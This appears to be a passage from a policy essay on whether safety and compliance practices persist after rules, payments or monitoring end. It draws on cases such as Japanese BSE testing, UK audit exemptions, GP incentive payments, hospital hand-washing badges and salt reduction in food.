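Safety law resembles civil rights law most closely in how it worked. Civil rights law banned discrimination without specifying how to prevent it, and OSHA, the safety regulator, set limits on workplace hazards but often left employers to decide how to meet them. In both fields, employers hired experts to work out what compliance meant, which gave the experts an interest in keeping the work going. Safety specialists also found business reasons for what they did. When OSHA lowered the limit for cotton dust in 1978, the textile industry fought it. But Dobbin and Sutton report that managers at one company automated production to reduce the dust and won over their executives by documenting the gains in productivity.

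Safety practices bear less resemblance to the effects that Miller measured. A workforce can keep changing without further effort from the employer, because new employees recommend people they know, but installing one machine guard does not lead to more. Employers can also judge whether new hiring methods find good workers, whereas the main benefit of a safety practice is often an accident that does not happen. After ten years without an accident, it is hard to tell whether the practice prevented accidents or was never needed. Automation at the cotton company paid for itself in ways that a manager could measure, and it would be a mistake to expect the same of a test whose main effect is to delay a sale.

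### The Indian textile plants

An experiment in India, which involved no law, tested whether routines can last on their own. From 2008 to 2010 a team of economists paid a consulting firm to improve management at textile plants near Mumbai, and in 2017 they went back to see what remained. The full study covered 28 plants owned by 17 family firms. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) scored each plant by the share of 38 practices it followed, such as recording defects, servicing looms before they broke down and holding daily meetings about quality. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at both the treatment and the control plants. They then spent four more months at the treatment plants, which had been chosen at random, helping to put the changes into effect.

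| | Before | After the programme (2011) | 2017 | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plants | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Control plants | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

In the published version of their study, Bloom and colleagues (2020) report that the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The retention share is slightly above half, apparently because plants also picked up a few new practices. The gap between treatment and control plants remained about 20 percentage points, and the treatment firms had copied many practices to their other plants. The economists and consultants had predicted a steeper decline. The exact figures are uncertain because the study included only 17 firms.

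Still, these practices should have been easy to keep. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the programme raised profits by about $325,000 a year per plant, roughly doubling them, and the firms did not pay for the consultants. Plants gave up half of these profitable practices, so it seems unwise to rely on habit to preserve practices that cost a firm money and mainly protect other people.

Plant managers and directors attributed about three fifths of the practices dropped at the treatment plants to a change of plant manager. Another common reason was that directors had become too busy with other parts of the business. This is a problem for the argument from routine, which relies on managers being too busy to cancel practices. Lack of attention can preserve a practice only if it can run without a manager. Every plant that had adopted preventive maintenance was still doing it in 2017, while daily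 meetings about defects were among the practices that plants most often dropped. Some daily work did last, including the monitoring of idle machines, which had an obvious effect on output.

The Indian plants also lacked the specialist departments that Dobbin and his colleagues describe. No professional association backed the new practices, and nobody's career depended on them. In many plants, one manager seems to have kept them going, and when that manager left, the successor had no particular reason to continue. A large firm whose safety department has its own budget should be more likely to keep its practices, at least until it reorganises the department. Where the work depends on one committed engineer, even a large firm is probably more like the Indian plants.

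## The view that customers, insurers and other rules keep practices in place

On this view, a practice survives the end of a requirement if someone other than the regulator wants it and can penalize the firm for dropping it. Many firms face such outside pressure. A supermarket can stop buying from a dairy that no longer logs its temperatures, and a bank can refuse a loan to a company with unreliable accounts. By contrast, the managers of the Indian textile plants could drop a daily meeting without anyone outside the firm objecting.

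This view can explain why some practices lapse as well as why others persist. Few people who buy timber ask how the sawmill's workers lift it, so Washington's sawmills had little outside reason to keep up their precautions after 2003. But investors care a great deal about whether a company's accounts are honest. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (Dedman, Kausar and Lennox, 2013) summarises a study of a sample of companies on the New York Stock Exchange, which found that 79% had their accounts audited by an outside accountant in 1926, before US law required listed companies to do so. Outsiders who can bring about a practice without a rule can presumably also keep it going after the rule is lifted.

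### How outside pressure works

Customers may pay more for a product because of a practice, or buy elsewhere if the firm drops it. Either way, the practice is worth more to the firm, which raises B in the decision rule. This requires that customers can see the practice or trust someone who checks it.

Insurers can write a practice into a contract. A fire insurer might offer a discount for sprinklers or refuse to cover a warehouse that has none, and it can send an inspector, which most customers can't. But it cares only about the losses it would have to pay for, so it has no financial reason to require practices that protect the warehouse's workers from back injuries.

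Courts can hold a firm liable for an injury even after a regulator lifts a safety requirement. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the firm took reasonable care. A firm that took a precaution for ten years and then stopped will struggle to argue that it didn't know about the danger or couldn't afford to prevent it. The threat of a lawsuit gives firms a reason to keep the precaution, as the threat of a fine would, but an injured person has to bring the case.

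Stricter rules elsewhere can keep a practice in place when it is expensive to follow two standards. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 units a year, 60,000 of them in a state that still requires a safety feature costing $2 a unit. Leaving the feature off the other 40,000 would save $80,000 a year. If that requires a second production line costing $100,000 a year, the firm will fit the feature to every unit. The argument is weaker for practices tied to a place, because a company can fit guards to the machines in one state's factory and leave them off in another's.

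A firm may also keep a practice because it expects the rule to return. Suppose the practice costs 30 a year more than it is worth to the firm, rebuilding it would cost 200, and the legislature will decide in two years whether to restore the rule. Keeping the practice until then costs 60. Dropping it means paying 200 if the rule returns, so the firm should keep it if it thinks the chance of the rule returning is above 30%.

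### Cattle testing in Japan

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle, and people who eat infected tissue can develop a fatal human form. Japan confirmed its first case in cattle in September 2001. From 18 October, local governments, which run the meat inspection stations, had to test all cattle slaughtered for food.

Experts soon questioned the value of testing young cattle. The tests look for abnormal proteins called prions, and a young cow's brain contains too few of them to show whether it has the disease (eFeedLink, July 2004). That autumn the national Food Safety Commission approved a report stating that cattle under 20 months old were difficult to test (eFeedLink, *Japan to End Blanket Tests for BSE*, 2004). On 1 August 2005 the government limited the requirement to cattle aged 21 months or more. But every local government decided to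 go on testing cattle of all ages (The Cattle Site, *Japan ends blanket testing for mad-cow disease*, 2005).

The change is barely visible in the official test counts. WAM's *牛海綿状脳症（BSE）のスクリーニング検査結果について* (2008), a table of national screening results, lists 1,265,620 tests in the year to March 2005 and 1,232,252 in the following year, a fall of less than 3%. Tests still required by law, on cattle aged 30 months or more, also fell slightly, so some of the decline probably reflects fewer animals being slaughtered.

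Money from the national government helped at first. In October 2004, eFeedLink (2004) reported that the government was paying local governments about 3 billion yen a year towards testing and had promised to keep helping those that volunteered to test every animal. But the subsidy for younger cattle, worth about 200 million yen a year according to FarmingUK's *Japan-BSE Testing*, ended in July 2008. Iwate Prefecture's *BSEスクリーニング検査対象月齢の見直しについて* (2013), an official timeline, confirms that all local governments continued testing without it.

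The 75 local governments still testing every animal stopped only in the summer of 2013, when the national government raised the age limit for testing to 48 months and asked them to end the practice. Chiba, where the first case occurred, was the last prefecture to agree, two days before the testing ended, according to The Japan Times' *Blanket tests for mad cow disease will end Sunday* (2013). Blanket testing had continued for almost eight years after the requirement was lifted and five years after the subsidy ended.

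The pressure came mainly from consumers. In an October 2004 Kyodo News survey, 25 of Japan's 47 prefectures said they would continue blanket testing to calm consumers, and another 21 were undecided but likely to follow, according to The Japan Times' *Most prefectures to continue blanket testing for mad cow* (2004). The number of undecided prefectures suggests that they were also watching each other. Japanese beef often sells under the name of its home region, and the first prefecture to stop would have sold the only untested beef in the country. Because buyers knew about the tests, competition probably made it harder for any one prefecture to stop, whereas it undermines practices that buyers can't see.

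If so, the tests were easiest to end if all local governments stopped together. The health ministry had told them in 2007 to stop the voluntary tests. After two Communist members of parliament objected, it said it would retract the instruction, according to *Do not end state subsidy for BSE tests on all cattle* (2007), an editorial in their party's newspaper, Akahata. By 2013 the ministry had a common date for stopping. It also had a better argument, because the World Organisation for Animal Health had just given Japan its lowest risk rating. It is hard to tell whether the common date or the better argument mattered more.

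Public bodies paid for these tests, so the case can't show that a slaughterhouse would have paid for them itself. It does show that customers can keep a practice going even when it adds little to their own safety. Aichi Prefecture's *牛の BSE 全頭検査の見直しについて*, a notice explaining the end of the tests, says that beef is kept safe by the ban on feeding cattle meat-and-bone meal and by the removal of risky tissue, such as the spinal cord, at slaughter. Testing checked that the feed ban was working. It evidently was, since no animal born in Japan after January 2002 had been found to have BSE by May 2013, according to MHLW, the health ministry.

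Explaining the science persuaded only some consumers. In a survey that The Cattle Site's *Japan Continues BSE Testing For all Cattle* (2008) describes, 46% of respondents agreed with testing only the older cattle after hearing the scientific case for it. The health minister defended the tests in 2013 as significant for "removing the people's insecurity", and that reassurance may well have been worth 200 million yen a year. But shoppers had much less opportunity to reward a farmer for using the right feed. Japan never lifted the feed ban, which mattered more than the tests, so nobody knows whether shoppers would have kept farmers following it.

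### Hygiene ratings on restaurant doors

The display of food hygiene ratings in England shows how much customer pressure can achieve when the law has never required a practice. Since 2010, food businesses in England, Wales and Northern Ireland have received a hygiene rating from 0 ("urgent improvement necessary") to 5 ("very good") after an inspection, along with a sticker showing the rating. Display has been mandatory in Wales since 2013 and in Northern Ireland since 2016, but it is voluntary in England.

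In late 2025, auditors posing as customers visited 1,336 businesses for the Food Standards Agency. They saw a food hygiene rating sticker at 95% of those in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England. The rate in England, where display is voluntary, was 55% in 2017, so display can become much more common without a legal requirement. Most English businesses that displayed a sticker thought it brought in customers.

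The average covers large differences by score in England, where 81% of businesses with a 5 displayed it, compared with 51% of those with a 4 and 29% of those with a 3. In Wales and Northern Ireland, the score made little difference. Among the few businesses in the main audit with a rating of 2 or less, 16 of 19 in Wales displayed a sticker, compared with 1 of 20 in England.

The agency also sent auditors to 413 English businesses with ratings of 0 to 2. They found 71 stickers, only one of which was valid. Of the 71 businesses with stickers, 42% displayed a 5 and 37% a 4. Most seem to have left an old sticker up after a worse inspection, so customers at these places would have been better off ignoring the stickers than trusting them.

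In theory, a business with a poor rating should not benefit for long from leaving it off display. If every business with a 5 displays it, customers will assume that a café without a sticker has at most a 4. Businesses with a 4 should then display theirs to avoid being taken for 3s, and so on down the scale. In England this process stops near the top of the scale, perhaps because a missing sticker can have an innocent explanation. Of the English businesses that told the agency they did not display one, 26% said they had nowhere suitable to put it and 18% said they had never received it. As long as such explanations are common, customers can't infer much from a missing sticker.

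Making businesses display their food hygiene ratings had a large effect in Northern Ireland. The share with a sticker visible from outside rose from 48% in 2016 to 82% in 2017, according to IFST's *Display of food hygiene ratings in England, Wales and Northern Ireland*. England, which had no such law, was at 49% in 2017, so it is a reasonable guide to what would have happened in Northern Ireland without one. By 2025 the share was 87% in Northern Ireland and 65% in England.

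If Northern Ireland repealed its law and display fell to the English level, 17 of the 39 points gained since 2016 would remain, a retention share of about 0.44. But customers seem to have produced a similar rise in England without a law, so little of what remained would be due to the rule.

Displaying a rating is also different from keeping a clean kitchen. Inspectors enforce the hygiene rules in all three countries, although many inspections paused for some months in 2020. The English figures therefore show what customers can do when a public authority has already inspected the kitchen and put the result on a sticker.

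### Vaccine mandates after the Supreme Court ruling

In the United States, employers faced outside pressure both for and against vaccine mandates. In November 2021 OSHA issued an emergency rule requiring businesses with at least 100 workers to have those workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested regularly. The Supreme Court blocked the rule on 13 January 2022 because it held that OSHA could regulate the hazards of work but not a general hazard of daily life. OSHA withdrew the emergency rule later that month but kept it as a proposal for a permanent one, according to HealthDay's *Biden administration withdraws vaccine mandate for large employers* (2022).

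Gartner, a research and consulting firm, polled employers within a week of the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Few Employers to Drop Vaccine Mandate After Supreme Court Rebuke* (2022) reports that 35% said they would go ahead with a vaccine mandate anyway, only 4% said they were dropping one, 12% were less likely to impose one and 29% had not decided. *How businesses are handling vaccine rules with no federal mandates* (Grabenstein, Hays and Rodriguez-Delgado, 2022) reports another result from Gartner's polling that week, in which 47% of 389 company leaders had a mandate or planned one. KVIA, a Texas television station, reported that the figure had been 45% in December.

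The ruling had little effect on these numbers, but they leave out the employers that the rule probably affected most. In December the other 55% of Gartner's respondents had planned to let workers choose between vaccination and testing, as the rule required. Many of them presumably dropped that plan in January, which a count of vaccine mandates would not show. Maurer (2022), in *Number of Workers Under Vaccine Orders Levels Off*, reports that the Society for Human Resource Management, a professional body, had found that most employers would not require vaccination if the rule fell.

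Many employers also adopted mandates independently of the rule. Maurer cites Gallup surveys in which the share of workers whose employer required vaccination rose from 5% in May 2021 to 19% in August, before President Biden announced the federal plan. The share reached 36% in October and then stayed level. Employers that acted before the announcement had their own reasons, which still applied after the ruling.

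Individual companies made different choices. Starbucks, with 228,000 US employees, dropped its vaccine requirement six days after the Supreme Court ruling, and Amtrak paused its requirement. General Electric was the first major company to halt its plans, while Honeywell, another large manufacturer, kept its policy, according to Bloomberg's *Few employers to drop vaccine mandate after Supreme Court ruling* (2022). Carhartt, a clothing company with more than 5,500 employees, kept its mandate and received praise and criticism for it.

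Carhartt told Grabenstein and colleagues that it was acting on a commitment to workplace safety, and a restaurant owner in Missouri said that many of his employees had wanted a mandate. Neither mentioned customers, insurers or courts. The outside pressure their article describes more often discouraged mandates. Employers worried that workers would leave for a rival without a mandate, and Bill Galston of the Brookings Institution pointed out that a federal rule would have removed this worry by binding everyone. Missouri Republicans proposed making employers liable for adverse effects of a vaccine they had required, so the threat of a lawsuit can also be a reason to drop a practice.

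State rules also gave some employers a reason to keep these practices and others a reason to drop them. California kept its own workplace standard, which required employers that didn't ask about vaccination to treat all staff as unvaccinated, so large employers there still had a reason to keep records. Tennessee had effectively banned employer mandates. In August 2021, LeMoyne-Owen College in Memphis required its staff to get vaccinated. It dropped the requirement when the state objected, reinstated it under the federal rule, and dropped it again after the ruling.

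The polls are weak evidence of how long the surviving mandates lasted, because Gartner surveyed employers within days of the ruling, when over a quarter were still undecided. The polls also can't show whether any employer kept a mandate because OSHA's proposal was still pending.

### British companies that kept their audits

Audits provide better evidence. British companies had to keep publishing their accounts even if they stopped having them audited, so researchers could see which companies stopped and what happened to them. An audit resembles some safety practices, though it is not one itself, in that the firm pays an outsider to check its work, mostly for the benefit of others.

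From 1967 every private company in Britain needed an audit. The government exempted the smallest in 1994 and then widened the exemption several times. The largest change came in January 2004, when a company could opt out if it met two of three conditions: sales of no more than £5.6 million, assets of no more than £2.8 million and no more than 50 employees.

Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, studied 5,139 companies that were first allowed to drop their audit in 2004. That year 3,440 (67%) kept it and 1,699 (33%) dropped it, according to *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, a summary Lennox wrote for Singapore's accountancy institute, ISCA. Credit ratings improved for the companies that kept the audit and worsened for those that dropped it.

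Companies that had an audit in both years had changed nothing, so Lennox and Pittman explain the improvement by what the audit signalled to lenders. While the law required an audit, lenders learned nothing about a company's attitude from it. Once companies could choose, having an audit suggested that a company had little to hide. Ending the requirement therefore made audits more valuable to the companies that kept them, which neither of the other two views would predict. But this benefit depends on some companies dropping out, because lenders learn nothing from an audit that every company has.

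The benefits of choosing an audit may have gone beyond ratings. *Real effects of the audit choice* (Kausar, Shroff and White) found that when lenders and investors could see that a company had chosen an audit, the company later borrowed more, invested more and performed better.

The early figures nevertheless overstate how long audits lasted. Dedman and colleagues followed a similar group for longer and found that 71% had an audit in 2004, 60% in 2005 and 52% in 2006. Their sample shrank from 6,274 companies to 3,706, so part of the decline may be due to changes in which companies were included. Dedman and colleagues suggest that some companies were slow to learn about the exemption, or had to wait until they could renegotiate loans that required an audit. A loan contract may therefore only delay the end of a practice.

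These percentages don't show how much of the requirement's effect lasted, because audits had been compulsory for so long that there is no recent figure from before the requirement. Half of these companies might have bought an audit in 2003 even if the law had not required one.

The companies that kept their audits were larger, had more shareholders and directors, and were more likely to issue new shares in the following year (15.4% against 11.2%). This fits the idea that outside owners wanted an audit. Debt, however, differed little, averaging 21.7% of assets at companies with an audit and 20.9% at those without. Dedman and colleagues think banks may ask small companies for information directly, or accept the directors' own property as security, and so have less need for an audit.

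Lenders come up more often when managers give their own reasons. Dedman and colleagues describe a survey of 204 Canadian finance chiefs after a similar exemption in 1994. In the first year, 73% had kept the audit, most often naming a lender's requirement as the reason. Britain exempted more companies in 2012, and *The impact of exempting small companies from statutory audit*, a 2017 report for the business ministry (BEIS), found that about 70% of those newly eligible still had an audit. Of the surveyed companies that still had audits, 17% gave lenders' requirements as a reason and 16% hadn't realised that they were exempt.

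Companies that keep the audit only because they don't know about the exemption may drop it once an accountant tells them. Among companies that became eligible in 2012, 87% of those that had dropped the audit knew about the change, compared with 63% of those that had kept it. Dropping the audit did not seem to hurt companies much. Only two respondents in the BEIS survey of 410 companies reported any unwelcome consequence, although a company might not notice a slightly worse credit rating until it next needed a loan.

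The BEIS survey also offers some support for the idea that firms keep a practice when they expect the requirement to return. Companies were less likely to use the exemption if they thought they might outgrow it within three years, which would bring the requirement back without any change in the law. But growing companies are also more likely to need a loan, so it is hard to tell which reason explains the difference.

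### Firms that outside pressure misses

Any case is easy to explain this way after the event, because someone nearly always wanted the practice to continue and someone else didn't. A fair test would measure the pressure before the requirement ends, then check whether the practice lasts longest where the pressure was strongest. The audit studies come close, because they use information about each company from 2003 to help explain its later choice. But Dedman and colleagues' model, which includes measures of size, ownership, risk and debt, explains only a small part of the differences between companies.

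Outside pressure also works only if the people who want the practice have something the firm needs. Shareholders can withhold money from a company with doubtful accounts. People downstream of a factory usually don't buy from it or lend to it, so they have to rely on the courts or another government.

Customers have little influence over a firm that sells mostly to passing tourists, or to other businesses that never ask how it operates. They also don't influence firms with records so poor that the firms do better by hiding them, such as England's low-rated restaurants. Insurers don't influence firms large enough to bear their own losses, and have less influence where the premium depends on the record of a whole industry, as it partly does in Washington's state fund. A lender has no influence over a company that finances itself from its profits.

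The threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a firm with few assets, because a company worth $1 million can lose no more than that, whether it causes $1 million of harm or $100 million. Lawsuits are also a weak substitute for a rule where an illness takes decades to appear, or where workers' compensation law stops employees from suing, as it generally does in the United States. Stricter rules in a neighbouring jurisdiction don't affect a café with a single branch. Firms that can restart a practice cheaply, or are too short of cash to plan two years ahead, won't keep it going just because the rule might return.

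Small, badly run firms with few assets and only local customers escape most of these pressures, and they are often the firms where a practice would prevent the most harm. Suppose a rule leads 100 firms to adopt a precaution that prevents every accident of a certain kind. Without it, 90 careful firms would each have one accident every ten years, and 10 careless firms would each have one every year, so the rule prevents 19 accidents a year. If the careful firms keep the precaution after repeal and the careless ones drop it, the retention share is 0.9, but the precaution now prevents only 9 of those 19 accidents.

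## Which practices go first when incentives and monitoring end

Some safety practices last longer than others within the same firm. A factory with no customer or insurer to satisfy may keep its fence but stop its weekly fire drill, which takes as much work in its tenth year as in its first. If the work of keeping a practice going decides whether it survives, practices that need fresh work every time should go first. The payment scheme for British family doctors is an unusually good test of this, because thousands of doctors' offices lost payments for many different tasks at once.

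### Paying doctors by target

According to Ho and colleagues, the Quality and Outcomes Framework began with more than 150 targets and provided 20 to 25% of surgeries' income. A typical target was for a certain share of patients with a chronic illness to have had a check, reached a healthy reading or received a drug. The results came from the surgeries' own electronic records.

In the decision rule above, losing such a payment counts the same as an expected fine. A surgery that will lose £1,000 if it skips a set of checks has the same financial reason to do them as one that is sure to be fined £1,000 for skipping them.

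Ending a payment differs from lifting a rule, so practices could lapse more or less after a repeal than they did when these payments ended. A repeal may suggest to firms that the legislature no longer thinks a practice worthwhile, whereas doctors who lost a payment still had clinical guidelines to follow and could be sued for negligence. But the payment was a more reliable incentive than most fines, which depend on an inspection, so the doctors may have lost more of an incentive than a typical firm does when a rule ends. The scheme is therefore a better guide to which practices lapse first than to how much of a rule's effect will disappear.

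### Which tasks fell furthest

Ho and colleagues compared results for 31 targets that no longer carried payments with projections from earlier trends. The table gives the median change for each type of task, in percentage points.

| Type of task | Example | Targets | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex process | Screening the eyes of patients with diabetes | 7 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
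| Simple process | Measuring blood pressure | 7 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Intermediate outcome | Keeping blood pressure below a set level | 11 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatment | Flu vaccination | 6 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

A nurse can carry out a simple process during a visit for something else, but a complex one usually needs its own appointment. If a surgery has 400 patients with diabetes and a foot check takes ten minutes, checking everyone once a year takes about 67 hours. Somebody also has to arrange each check. A repeat prescription for aspirin takes some effort to start but very little to continue, and it carries on unless somebody stops it.

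Most of these figures come from England's removal of some payments in 2014 and Scotland's abolition of the whole scheme in 2016. Scotland seems to supply five of the six treatment targets but only two of the seven complex ones, so the gap between these types could partly reflect differences between the two events.

The order is much the same within Scotland, though. After three years, the largest gap with England was in recorded mental health care plans, at about 40 percentage points. The next largest was in foot checks for patients with diabetes, which Morales and colleagues put at 22.8 points. Six measures of blood pressure control were down by 10.4 to 18.5 points, and three measures of blood sugar control by 2.1 to 5.0. Among heart patients, neither flu vaccination (down 3.2 points) nor the use of anticlotting drugs had changed significantly.

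The drugs provide stronger evidence of persistence than heart patients' flu vaccination does. The vaccination estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a fall of more than 7 points, and surgeries also earned a separate fee for each flu jab, which may have helped keep vaccination up.

Ho and colleagues found no correlation between how well surgeries were doing on a target just before its payment ended and how far the results then fell, so a practice that nearly everyone follows may not have become a habit. Recorded quality had been broadly stable before the withdrawals, and the government had come to believe that it was paying to maintain quality rather than improve it. The falls suggest that the payments had indeed been maintaining quality, at least in the records.

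### How much of the fall was care?

Differences in how tasks are recorded could also explain the pattern in the table, because the record can differ from the care given more easily for some tasks than for others. A care plan counts only if somebody ticks the box, while a prescription enters the record automatically.

Missing records affect the outcome targets too, because the scheme counted patients without a blood pressure reading as not having their blood pressure under control. In Scotland, the recorded share of patients with high blood pressure who had it under control fell from 79.0% to 65.2% between 2013–14 and 2018–19. That whole fall could have happened without any change in patients' blood pressure if surgeries had stopped entering readings for about one in six of the patients who had it under control.

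Performance recorded while the incentives were in place may also have been overstated. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and tended to be right at the target.

Doctors had targets for both blood pressure and blood sugar in patients with diabetes. After the scheme ended, control of blood pressure fell by 10.4 or 12.7 points, depending on the threshold, and control of blood sugar by no more than 5.0. Differences in recording probably explain much of this gap, because laboratories send blood sugar results straight into the record, while a nurse has to enter a blood pressure reading in the right field. Morales and colleagues therefore gave most weight to treatments and blood sugar, and concluded that ending the scheme probably had small negative effects on actual care.

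The English withdrawals of 2014 suggest a somewhat larger effect. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 12 targets that lost their payments and 6 that kept them, at 2,819 surgeries with more than 20 million patients. Records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 points in the first year, probably in part because doctors recorded less of the advice they gave. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points. Laboratories report those tests automatically, so some patients evidently missed a blood test they would have had under the scheme. Results on the six targets that kept their payments barely changed.

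Even where these losses were real, they may have done little harm. Ho and colleagues report that deaths related to the scheme's targets did not fall faster in the UK than in comparable countries after the payments began. But hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent fell faster than other admissions, though other policies may have contributed.

### Does running cost explain the order?

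Comparing only tasks that computers record automatically largely rules out the possibility that staff kept doing the work but stopped recording it. Thyroid testing fell by 12.1 points in a year in England, while the use of anticlotting drugs fell by 0.8 points in Scotland. For a thyroid test, the surgery has to call the patient in, take blood and read the result each year. This fits the view that practices requiring more continuing work are dropped first.

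Results on the blood sugar targets fell much less, even though those tests also require blood. One reason may be that patients with diabetes visit the surgery often anyway, so another test adds little work. Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, found that people with serious mental illness who also had a condition such as diabetes were very likely to get their health checks, and noted that doctors monitor them more closely. If so, the ongoing effort that matters is the work a task adds to what the surgery already does, which can be much less than the task would take on its own.

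However, the effort a task takes can't fully explain which practices fell most, because simple processes take little effort but fell further than intermediate outcomes. Doctors may also have kept the tasks that they thought did most for patients. In the decision rule, aspirin for a heart patient has a low C and a high B, while a care plan that nobody reads has a high C and a low B. This second explanation is especially hard to rule out for the English payments, because officials sometimes withdrew a payment when they thought the care was less important. Telling the two explanations apart would require a task that doctors value highly but find laborious. Foot checks for patients with diabetes might qualify, and they fell a long way, but they are also one of the tasks that surgeries record by ticking a box.

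Studies that found no decline give some support to the running-cost view. In three of the studies that Morales and colleagues reviewed, the payments had been part of a larger package of improvements, and quality did not fall after the payments ended. Another trial, on screening patients for heavy drinking, tested payments separately from training and support. Nine months later, only the training and support were still having an effect. Training is largely a one-off cost, since a doctor who has learned how to raise an awkward subject can keep using the skill without further spending.

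A replacement payment may also limit the loss. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, 29 of 36 surgeries left the national scheme when local health officials offered them a different one with broader aims and no loss of income. Their results on the national targets fell only slightly, according to *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* by Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024). The surgeries had chosen to leave, though, and the study compares only one year with the next.

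### Hand-washing and electronic badges

Washing one's hands is quick, but the time adds up over a hospital shift. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, published by the university of one of the researchers, cites an official estimate that a nurse may need to do it up to 100 times in 12 hours, which would take more than half an hour at 20 seconds each time. In an earlier study by the same team, hospital staff washed their hands on 43% of the required occasions at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35% by the end.

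In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied hospitals that gave staff electronic badges to track whether they used the soap or sanitiser dispenser when they entered a patient's room. The data cover more than 5,200 staff in 71 units at 42 hospitals between February 2010 and August 2013. Because the units introduced the badges at different times, the researchers could separate their effect from any general trend in hand-washing.

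Hand-washing increased at once and kept rising for about 20 months. It then declined, although the monitoring continued. By the third year, according to UCLA Anderson Review, it was back to its level in the first month with badges, which was still well above the starting point. So part of a gain can disappear while a requirement is still in force, and a researcher who uses the peak as the "during" level will overstate the effect of lifting the requirement.

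Some units later gave up the badges but kept counting how often staff used the dispensers. Hand-washing in those units fell below its level before the badges were introduced. *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016), a trade-press article in RFID Journal, gives rates of about 46% before the badges, 55% with them and 44% afterwards. UCLA Anderson Review describes a steeper fall at these units, from 35 dispenser uses per bed per day to 28.4. But it also gives 28.4 as the starting level across all the units, so one of those figures may be a mistake.

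Few units stopped monitoring. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) put the number at nine in a conference abstract with the same title as the paper. RFID Journal reports 12 units at nine hospitals and says they typically stopped after about a year, when the budget ran out. A hospital short of money may also have had fewer nurses, or managers with more urgent problems, and either could have reduced hand-washing.

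The baseline also comes from a few weeks when the dispensers could already count their own use, so staff may have known that the badges were coming and started to behave better early. The researchers didn't visit the hospitals. They relied on data from Proventix, which sells the system, and couldn't see what else managers changed when the badges were removed. It still seems fairly believable that the gains disappeared, since the doctors' results point the same way. The claim that hand-washing ended up worse than before is much less certain, especially if the true difference is only two percentage points.

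### Crowding out

The researchers attribute the drop below the starting level to crowding out. If the badges had replaced nurses' own concern about infecting patients, nurses had neither reason to wash their hands once the checking ended.

The decision rule can show how this would work. Suppose a precaution is worth 60 to a nurse and the effort involved counts 50 against it, so she takes it without any prompting. Under monitoring, she gradually comes to value it at 40, but she keeps taking it because she expects a penalty worth 100 for skipping it. When the monitoring ends, the effort outweighs the value she places on the precaution, so she stops doing something she did before anyone watched her.

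If this is common, a temporary requirement can be worse than none. But the hand-washing study provides no direct evidence about motives. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, said in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that they did "not have the data to get into the underlying psychology".

RFID Journal mentions another possibility, that staff took the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand-washing. If so, the hospital could safely remove the badges as long as it showed in some other way that hand-washing still mattered. But if monitoring weakens people's own motives, the damage is done before monitoring ends, and the hospital should have thought harder about starting it.

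One of the study's results doesn't fit well with crowding out. Units where more staff already washed their hands gained more from the badges than units where fewer did. Staff in the better units presumably had stronger motives of their own, so these units should have gained less if the badges were displacing those motives. This result isn't decisive, because the displacement might take a year or two to develop.

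The doctors' results are also ambiguous. For 14 groups of targets, Ho and colleagues had data on both the start and the end of payment. After three years, the median gain from starting was 1.4 points and the median loss from ending was 3.9. Crowding out would make the loss larger than the gain, but so would an error in projecting the earlier trend. If care would have improved more slowly without the payments than projected, the true gain was more than 1.4 points, and the loss may only have cancelled it.

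Surgeries seem able to resume health checks after cutting back on them. Matias and colleagues found that some checks for people with serious mental illness, such as recording weight and cholesterol, fell immediately when the payment ended and rose again when it returned. Doctors may simply have been responding to the payment both times, so we can't infer much about their own motives from this. But the recovery suggests that surgeries still had the skills and staff to do the checks.

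Researchers also use "crowding out" to mean that paid tasks take time away from unpaid ones. Ho and colleagues report that, three years after the scheme began, 19 measures of care that it didn't pay for were a median of 1.9 points below their earlier trend. When a payment ends, some of the time spent on the paid task may go back to neglected work. Scotland's government hoped for this when it abolished the scheme. Morales and colleagues had no data on care that the scheme didn't pay for, so their figures may overstate what patients lost overall.

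### Salt in British food

A baker who cuts the salt in a loaf has to develop the new recipe only once, and the less salty loaf then costs no more to make than the old one. When incentives and monitoring end, the new recipes should therefore last much better than foot checks, which take work every time.

The UK began its campaign to cut salt in processed food in 2003. In 2006 the Food Standards Agency set targets for 85 types of food. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* describes how the agency tracked progress with a databank of salt levels in food products and repeated surveys that measured the salt in people's urine. Between 2004 and 2011, salt levels fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and by 25% in sweet biscuits.

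The targets were voluntary, and a company that missed one faced no fine, but a public body set them and checked the results. In 2011 the government replaced this arrangement with the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership that gave food companies more freedom to set targets and monitor their own progress.

*Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) found that salt intake kept falling after the change, but at a little over half the earlier pace. The yearly drop in daily intake shrank from 0.20 to 0.11 grams among men and from 0.12 to 0.07 grams among women.

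There is little sign that companies put the salt back. Gressier, Sassi and Frost (2021), in *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior*, compared the food that people in the UK ate in 2008–09 and 2016–17. Sodium, the part of salt that raises blood pressure, fell by 17% relative to the weight of food and drink, mostly because companies changed their recipes. Some recipes became saltier, but they added back only about a ninth of the sodium that other recipe changes removed. If companies had widely reversed their earlier cuts after 2011, that share should have been larger.

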